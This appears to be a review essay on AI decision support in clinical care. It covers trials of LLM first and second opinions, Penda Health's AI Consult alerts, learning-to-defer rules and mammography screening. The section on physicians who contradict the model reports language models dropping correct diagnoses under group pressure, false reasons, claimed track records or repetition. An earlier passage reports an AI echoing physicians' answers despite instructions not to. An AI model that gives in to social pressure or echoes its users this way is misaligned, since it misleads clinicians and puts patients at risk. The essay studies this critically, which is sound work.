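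A silent monitor leaves the clinician alone in most cases. It can speak only after she has typed enough to reveal a mistake, so it has to interrupt her and ask her to change something. If it does this too often, she starts to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. False alarms are hard to avoid when serious mistakes are uncommon. Let p be the share of decisions that contain a serious mistake, h the share of those mistakes that trigger an alert, and f the share of sound decisions that trigger one anyway. Then:

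**share of alerts that are justified = p · h / (p · h + (1 − p) · f)**

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions contain a serious mistake. A monitor that catches 80% of the mistakes and flags 10% of the sound decisions raises 40 justified alerts and 95 false ones, so 30% of its alerts are justified. A monitor with a stricter threshold might catch 60% of the mistakes and flag 2% of the sound decisions, raising 30 justified alerts and 19 false ones, so 61% are justified. If clinicians act on half of the justified alerts from the first monitor and 80% of those from the second, they correct 20 mistakes with the first and 24 with the second, even though the second detects fewer.

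### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two sequences. Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group each came from.

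The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions on how to collaborate. In one group, 27 physicians gave it the case and saw its diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its reply.

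The AI also combined the two assessments in a table. Each row named a possible diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and the findings that supported or contradicted it. The physician could then question the AI about any of this. Physicians in the second-opinion group saw the table straight after the AI's answer, while those in the first-opinion group could choose whether to see it. The table is closer to Miller's Prudence than a bare recommendation, because it includes evidence against the AI's diagnoses.

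Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% with the AI as a second opinion, and 85% with it as a first opinion. Both improvements were significant. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the first-opinion and second-opinion groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the first-opinion group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly.

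These results favour showing the advice first, but the AI was much better than the physicians at these cases. The result could be different with a system that is often wrong.

After the second-opinion group saw the AI's answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Yet 97% of the group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the advice had helped. The 75% baseline comes from this group's first answers, not from a separate group working without AI, so some of the rise to 82% may have come from looking at the case again.

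Asking the physician to go first can also anchor the AI. Its instructions were to disregard her answers in its own assessment, but it didn't always. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. An AI that repeats a physician's ideas gives her little new to think about, and she may mistake the repetition for confirmation. A designer could avoid this by having the AI assess the case before it receives her answers, and showing her its assessment only after she has committed to her own.

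*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had tested an ordinary LLM with the same cases and marking scheme. Access to the LLM did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the LLM alone did much better than the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the collaborative design. They may be right, but familiarity with generative AI could explain part of the difference, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with about 8% in theirs. Both groups in the Everett trial had access to the synthesis, so the trial cannot show how much the synthesis contributed. The AI failed to produce one in 10% of second-opinion cases.

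### Wrong advice

Two trials by researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, looked at what physicians do when an LLM's advice is wrong. The first appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026, after circulating as a preprint called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In this trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received six fictitious cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either advice without errors or advice with clinically significant errors inserted.

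According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Neither the course nor the freedom to leave the advice unread fully protected them. But the comparison group received good advice, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of right advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians exposed to the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

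One way to protect people from bad advice is to make them think before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of such forcing functions. In this online experiment, 199 people chose ingredient substitutes to make meals lower in carbohydrates. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another required people to choose first, and a third made them wait for the suggestion. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater on average for people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing functions may help less with people who are not inclined to examine advice.

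Later tests with professionals are less encouraging. Veterinary radiologists who had to commit to an answer first accepted less of the advice, whether it was good or bad, so the requirement made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who committed first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer at once, and they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. A forcing function takes extra time in every case, which is hard to justify if the advice is usually better than the clinician's first idea.

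The second Lahore trial tried to direct physicians' attention to the cases that needed it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe it in a June preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians could again choose whether to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

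Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to anchor their general level of trust. They also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

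This is a promising result for something that takes a physician a few seconds to read. Because the two parts of the nudge appeared together, the trial can't show which one worked. The colours also did some of the physician's checking, which works only if the other LLMs detect the error. They can probably detect a deliberately inserted mistake more easily than one they would all make themselves. If the LLMs share a mistake, they may give it a reassuring colour and make it more persuasive.

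Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which would be extraordinary in practice. Suppose the colours work like the first monitor described above, flagging 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Then 89% of the warnings are justified when half of all recommendations are wrong, but only 30% are when one in 20 is wrong. At that lower error rate, physicians may learn to ignore the colour.

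### AI Consult's traffic lights

AI Consult is probably the most thoroughly studied silent monitor that uses an LLM. Its developer, Penda Health, is a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and treats people of all ages for almost anything. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

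*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that in the first version of the tool, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. This resembles the design in the meal experiment that showed advice only on request. Penda's version worked poorly in a busy clinic, where clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

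The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of the medical record. Whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and means the model flagged no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up about a serious risk. The clinician has to acknowledge it before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

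Njeri gives an example of a yellow alert that helped. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and when she listened she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In early tests, the model checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Checking too early produced feedback on work the clinician hadn't finished. At one stage, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could lead to a series of inappropriate pop-ups. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

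The team had to decide what was serious enough for a red alert. They wanted missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, to trigger one because clinicians need these to choose tests and make a diagnosis. They chose a more lenient standard for gaps in the patient's history. The alerts about these gaps were often reasonable, but satisfying all of them would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally kept. Clinicians still complained of unnecessary alerts in the final version. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, despite having recorded that the patient vomited everything taken by mouth.

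### Fewer errors, with encouragement

To study the tool, Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", where it recorded alerts but did not show them. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

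In the main part of the study, which began in March, the clinicians who could see the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other.

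Several things make these results less impressive. The raters judged the notes and not the patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care. Raters' agreement about whether a visit contained an error was only fair. OpenAI funded the study, and all but one of its authors worked at OpenAI or Penda. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda called patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

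The ratings also show that a green result should not reassure a clinician much. The raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final colour for the diagnosis was green, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 46.2% for red. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relationship with the error rate. Such a monitor can make clinicians more careful when it flags a problem but less careful when it doesn't, and the study did not measure that loss of care separately.

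The tool had much less effect during its first month. In February, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, and the difference was not significant. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which was between 35% and 40% in both groups at the start. Clinicians who could see the alerts were therefore resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who could not. Managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that they had to persuade clinicians to act on them.

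They appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. They also told each clinician how her rate of unresolved red alerts compared with her colleagues', and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The overall rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Towards the end, the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts began to leave more of them unresolved again.

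Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that such a tool needs active deployment. It probably does, but Penda did not randomly assign which clinicians received encouragement. During February, its engineers also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable, and the clinicians gained a month's experience. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also carries a risk, because it rewards them for resolving alerts even when the software is wrong.

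A patient's survival may depend on whether a clinician sees an alert and acts on it. In the first month, an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but the pop-ups were unreliable then and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had recorded red alerts in shadow mode, where nobody could see them. Penda's reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable.

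### The randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 of Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

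Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but this result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics did not contribute patients evenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic, the AI group looks worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but the 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

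The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic estimate of the effect. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before and may have kept habits they learned from it. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had promoted it heavily in the earlier study. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so they have less room to improve than clinicians at many other clinics.

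Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they strengthen the suspicion that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave. The one measurable benefit outside the notes was that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the LLM cost about four cents.

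### What clinicians did with red alerts

An expert panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts in the trial. The panel considered 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

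The panel judged 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians had followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. Even if all 195 were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete refusals must have been unjustified too. Since the panel approved of most of the advice, the main problem appears to have been under-reliance. A clinician who has to look at a compulsory pop-up may still disagree with the advice or lack the time to act on it.

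The panel's verdict does not show that patients came to harm in the other 71.6% of cases, or that the clinicians were always wrong. The trial found no sign that the tool affected safety. A clinician may also know that the patient can't pay for a test or has refused a drug, while a reviewer who has only the notes may not. The reviewers saw the AI's advice when they judged each response, so it may have anchored them as well. They might have been more lenient if they had first written down what they would have done.

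It is also unclear how much the alerts changed clinicians' decisions, because a clinician who followed half of the advice might have planned to do that anyway. Comparing these visits with similar ones in shadow mode would help settle this. A sample of red alerts also leaves out any serious mistakes that the model failed to flag.

The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better. A better model might catch more mistakes and raise fewer pointless alerts. But clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of GPT-4o's advice, even though the panel thought nearly all of it was safe, so accuracy was probably not the main obstacle. Another may have been that correct advice was often unhelpful. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time.

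## When the system should hand over, hold its view or yield

An advisory system can answer a case or hand it over to the clinician, and it can keep or change an answer the clinician rejects. Both choices depend on who is more likely to be right about that patient, which is harder to find out than who is right more often overall.

### Comparing the model with the clinician

In the oldest approach, the model answers when its confidence is above a fixed threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores the person who receives the case. They imagined a model that detects unpigmented melanomas poorly and therefore passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the model learns to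 hand over cases based on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove which rule leads to the fewest errors. For a given case, let a be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and u the probability that the clinician's answer is right. (Earlier these letters stood for averages over all cases. Here they describe cases like this one.) The chance of an error is 1 − a if the model decides and 1 − u if the clinician does. Picking the smaller of the two in every case gives the fewest errors overall, so the rule is:

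**hand over when u ≥ a**

Suppose a model is 75% likely to be right about whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, and a clinician would be right about 82% of such patients. The system should hand the case over, because that gives 82 correct decisions in 100 cases instead of 75. A fixed threshold for the model's confidence can go wrong in either direction. With a threshold of 70%, the model would keep this case, and with one of 80%, it would hand the case over even to a clinician who would be right only 60% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag also include a penalty for consulting the expert. Here, handing over is not worthwhile if the clinician's time on one case is worth more than 0.07 of an error.

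Whether the model should hand over a case can also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia in 100 patients. If the hospital treats them all, 25 will get antibiotics they don't need. A clinician would make only 18 errors on the same patients, missing 8 pneumonias and giving unnecessary antibiotics to 10 patients. If missing a pneumonia is five times as harmful as giving unnecessary antibiotics, her errors add up to 50 units of harm (8 × 5 + 10), compared with 25 for the model. The model should then keep these cases, even though it is wrong more often. In this example, the same is true whenever a missed pneumonia is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as unnecessary antibiotics.

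Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model before adding the rule for handing over cases can waste the model's abilities. In their example, a simple model has to classify people from two groups, and the expert is always right about one of them. A model that learns from everyone may do badly on both groups, whereas one trained together with the rule can leave the expert's group to the expert and concentrate on the other. Madras and colleagues add that a doctor may be less accurate for some groups of patients because of bias. A less biased model should then hand over fewer cases from the group that the doctor treats unfairly.

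These methods assume that the model decides alone in the cases it keeps. In an advisory system the clinician makes every decision, so the designer should compare her accuracy with and without the advice. Advice from a less accurate model can still help her a little. Suppose the clinician who is right 82% of the time sees the answers of the model that is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she accepts correct and wrong advice at the average rates Berger and colleagues found, the earlier formula for net gain gives an improvement of half a percentage point.

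### What the rule needs to know

To apply the rule, a hospital has to estimate how accurate its clinicians are on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from past cases that include the patient's data, the correct answer and the expert's decision. Hospitals have many recorded decisions but often lack a correct answer to compare them with, as with the sepsis plans. Once a system is in use, clinicians make fewer decisions without its advice, so the estimates of their unaided accuracy go out of date.

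A single clinician may not have seen enough unusual cases for a reliable estimate of how well they handle them. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This is practical, but the system would then hand over a case to the trainee on duty based on how well the average clinician performs. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on these gaps, including methods for dealing with missing expert decisions, controlling each expert's workload, and coping with experts who vary.

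The clinician may also have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks or what the family has said. This is one of the best reasons to hand over a case, but the system has to predict when that information will matter without having access to it.

The rule also requires knowing how accurate the clinician is on the cases she will receive, which are mostly the difficult ones. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to say whether an animal was present. Individual volunteers had been correct on 96.1% of the images and the model on 97.2%. The model handed over the images whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range, about 1% of the total. This would cut human review from about 109,000 images a month to about 1,000.

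When people saw 80 of the handed-over images without any message from the AI, they were right only 58.4% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The comparison with the 96% figure probably overstates the drop, because the two figures come from different people and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right about exactly half. Even so, a designer who expected people to be 96% accurate on these images would be badly wrong.

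### When people know that the system has handed over

Most evaluations of handing over are simulations that combine a model's past answers with people's past answers. They assume that people who know the system has withheld its answer will decide as they would without the system. Bondi and colleagues were among the first to test this assumption. Each of their 198 participants saw some images with no message, some with a message that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both.

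Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the message that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw nothing. The researchers suspect that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Compared with showing neither the prediction nor the message, showing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised accuracy by only 5.1 points when it was right. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers and were less sure about the images it got wrong, so its wrong answers could influence them more.

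This suggests that a system should announce that it is handing over and not show its guess. A newer experiment with clinicians makes the announcement look less safe. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination of these. The clinicians decided whether to treat each condition, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

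The researchers analysed the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, along with the few for which it withheld a correct one. Clinicians were right in 62% of these decisions when they worked without AI, 50% when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, and 55% when the AI withheld them. The 55% was not significantly different from the result for working alone. Withholding the predictions kept clinicians from giving more unnecessary treatment than they did alone, but they still missed more of the treatments patients needed (42%, compared with 31% alone).

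Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for heart failure as a sign that the patient did not have it. They might also have paid more attention to the diagnoses for which the AI showed a prediction. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so an explanation at the start was apparently not enough. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the clinicians with experience were also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference. Training might help, though nobody in this study received more than a short introduction.

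This result is worrying because the researchers gave the system an unrealistic advantage. They used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system never showed a wrong one. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. The AI also withheld predictions for only some of the questions, whereas in the Serengeti experiment a viewer who saw a photograph with no prediction had no other predictions to compare it with.

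### Handing over in breast cancer screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system that hands over uncertain cases in routine care. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference decides whether to call her back for more tests.

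The system, made by the company Vara, has two thresholds. It tags examinations that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists see this tag in their list before they open the images. It also selects about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious, but doesn't show this to the radiologist at first. If she reads one of these as unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The system makes no prediction for the remaining examinations, roughly 40%, and leaves them to the radiologists.

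The safety net therefore works like a silent monitor, while the normal tag is advice given before the radiologist's assessment. In the group where at least one radiologist used the system, the safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the system had tagged as normal.

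After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), without calling back more women. This is much better evidence than a simulation, but radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for suspicious images. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Employees of Vara took part in the study.

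The study did not follow women long enough to show whether the extra diagnoses helped them. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these tumours would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

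PRAIM's system hands over cases based on its own confidence, without estimating how accurate the radiologists will be. It doesn't announce these handovers, but radiologists can learn a lot from the absence of a "normal" tag. In the AI group, they found cancer in about 16 of every 1,000 examinations without the tag, compared with about 0.13 per 1,000 with it. They spent an average of 67 seconds on untagged examinations and 39 seconds on tagged ones. That seems a sensible use of their time, provided the tag doesn't make them overlook a cancer.

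The next step would be to let the system decide alone on the examinations it tags as normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that this would remove 56.7% of the reading work. Compared with ordinary screening, cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher and 15% fewer women would be called back. The missed cancers would include the 20 that radiologists found despite the tag. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and on what radiologists could do with the time saved.

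### Physicians who contradict the model

When a clinician rejects a language model's answer, the model may give it up even if it is correct, because of who she is or how often she repeats herself. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, using 308 exam-style questions about patients, each with five possible answers. They ran the test in August 2026.

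In the main test of group pressure, the model first answered correctly. It then read that one physician, three unanimous physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed with its diagnosis. In some versions, the message added that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer when the message did not propose an alternative.

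| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| One physician, guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Three physicians, guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Committee, guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

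Naming a particular wrong answer changed GPT-4o's results. It then switched in 1.4% of cases for one physician, 22.0% for three and 24.1% for the committee. With guideline support, these rates fell to between 0% and 1.3%.

All three models resisted a single physician and gave way much more often to a group. This can be reasonable. Suppose a model gives its answer an 80% chance of being right, and a typical physician would reject a right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. After one physician disagrees, that chance should fall to 57%. After three disagree independently, it should fall to 13%. But if the second and third merely repeated the first one's opinion, it should stay at about 57%. The models were not told whether the three physicians had reached their views independently. Because the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, every switch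 counted as a mistake, including switches that would have been reasonable given the information the model had.

The sentence mentioning the guideline had its effect even though no model looked up the guideline or checked that it existed. A mistaken claim about a guideline might therefore protect a wrong answer just as well, but the researchers did not test that.

A system that never changed its answer would pass the group test, but it would also keep its wrong answers when a physician corrected them. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a reverse test with GPT-4o, in which the model started with a wrong answer and a single physician gave the right one. GPT-4o corrected itself in 19.6% of cases when the physician gave only the answer, and in 93.5% when the physician also gave valid reasons. In the matching test, where GPT-4o started with the right answer, it switched to the physician's wrong answer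 in 1.2% of cases without reasons and in 31.2% with plausible but false ones. The researchers had GPT-4o write the false reasons, so a real physician's mistaken argument might be more or less convincing. They did not run a reverse test with three physicians or a committee.

GPT-4o could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. On these figures, responding to arguments would make its final answers more accurate as long as the physician was right in more than a quarter of their disagreements. But the physician's decision matters more to the patient than the model's final answer. She can still overrule the model if it wrongly keeps its answer, but if it wrongly changes its answer, she loses an objection that might have stopped her from making a mistake, and a system that reports only its latest answer hides this loss.

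Other experiments in the same study found that models gave weight to things that should matter little or not at all. GPT-4o adopted a physician's answer slightly more often if the physician came from the United States than from Cameroon (6.4% against 4.3% of the cases where the two disagreed). Stating that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases, instead of six of them, raised the rate from 5.8% to 18.8%. A track record is relevant if it is true, but the model had no evidence for it beyond the user's statement. After ten rounds of the same unexplained disagreement, GPT-4o had changed 13.4% of its originally correct answers to wrong ones.

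GPT-4o could also be too hard to persuade. When a medical student supplied the correct answer along with the case, the model did slightly worse than when it received no opinion. In another test, it corrected its mistakes in 34.8% of cases when it wasn't told which answer was its own, compared with 19.6% when a physician contradicted it directly. Zhu and colleagues point out that making models harder to persuade would not solve this problem.

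### Rules for a disagreement

A decision support system can carry out a clinician's order without changing its own assessment. If she decides to give a patient no more fluid, for example, the hospital can respect her authority by following that decision and still keep the system's warning in the record. Always yielding to the clinician is the simplest rule. It saves time, and she is responsible for the decision anyway, but a system that yields whenever she objects cannot catch her mistakes.

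A second rule is for the system to restate its advice with reasons. This preserves the objection and gives the clinician something specific to check. It can also wear her down, and if the system repeated its argument after every refusal, she would soon dismiss it as she does other alerts. If the advice rests on a faulty measurement, restating it repeats the error. One restatement seems enough, especially if it names the finding the advice depends on.

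The system could instead change its answer only when it receives new evidence, such as a scan result. This rule would remove the effects of rank, nationality and repetition. But it would also have excluded many of the valid reasons that corrected most of GPT-4o's errors, because they were arguments about cases whose facts the model already had. An experienced physician's disagreement is also weak evidence in itself, as the calculation above shows. A more workable rule would let the system respond to arguments as well as facts, but require it to check them against the patient's record or the text of a guideline where it can. The system should also show its original answer beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

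The last option is to call a second person. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, defend a version of this for diagnosis, the "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis, and then the AI gives its own. If they agree, the physician can treat her diagnosis as confirmed. If they disagree, she should consult another physician. Kempt and Nagel argue that disagreement places a greater burden on her to justify her decision, whichever diagnosis she chooses, and that a colleague can help her meet it.

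In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply that the burden of proof is symmetrical, and that a physician who agrees with an AI also needs to justify her decision. Arithmetic gives some support to both sides. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, the physician is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 38 of every 100 cases. They agree in the other 62 and are both wrong in 6 of those. The answer they agree on is therefore right about 90% of the time, which is reasonable confirmation, but if every disagreement goes to a second physician, she has to review more than a third of all cases.

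Now suppose that difficult cases confuse both the physician and the system, so that they give the same wrong answer in 15 of every 100 cases. They disagree in only 20 cases, so fewer cases go to a second physician. But nearly a fifth of their agreements are wrong, and the second physician sees none of those. A hospital using this rule would also need to check a sample of agreements, particularly for illnesses that are easy to miss.

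The rule also depends on the physician going first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that physicians might ask for the AI's diagnosis first and then settle on one that matches it. That would produce agreement without independent judgement. They suggest a system that responds only after the physician enters a diagnosis, along with an appeal to physicians' professional ethics. The software can enforce the order, but a tired physician could still type a quick guess to see the AI's answer.

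The disagreement can also disappear before anyone calls a colleague if the physician argues with a language model until it yields. The rule should therefore apply to the system's first answer, recorded before the physician objects. The colleague should form an opinion before seeing either answer, since an AI's wrong answer could sway a second person as easily as the first.

Calling someone takes time, so it is better suited to questions about a biopsy result that can wait until tomorrow than to the treatment of a patient in septic shock. A small clinic may also have nobody to call. Hospitals could reserve these calls for disagreements where one of the two options could cause serious harm. For most other disagreements, it seems a reasonable compromise for the system to state its objection once, respond to reasons it can check and then let the clinician proceed, although no study has compared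 these rules with one another.

### What overrides can reveal

All of these rules treat the clinician's disagreement as something to settle, but it can also show that the system is broken. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child abuse and neglect hotline where workers decide which reports deserve investigation. An algorithm gave them a risk score for each report. Some of the scores were wrong, which gave the researchers a rare chance to see how experienced workers respond to real mistakes rather than ones planted by an experimenter.

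The workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, explains that the software had miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services. The workers could look up the correct records themselves. They also used their experience and outside information to select some reports for investigation despite low scores.

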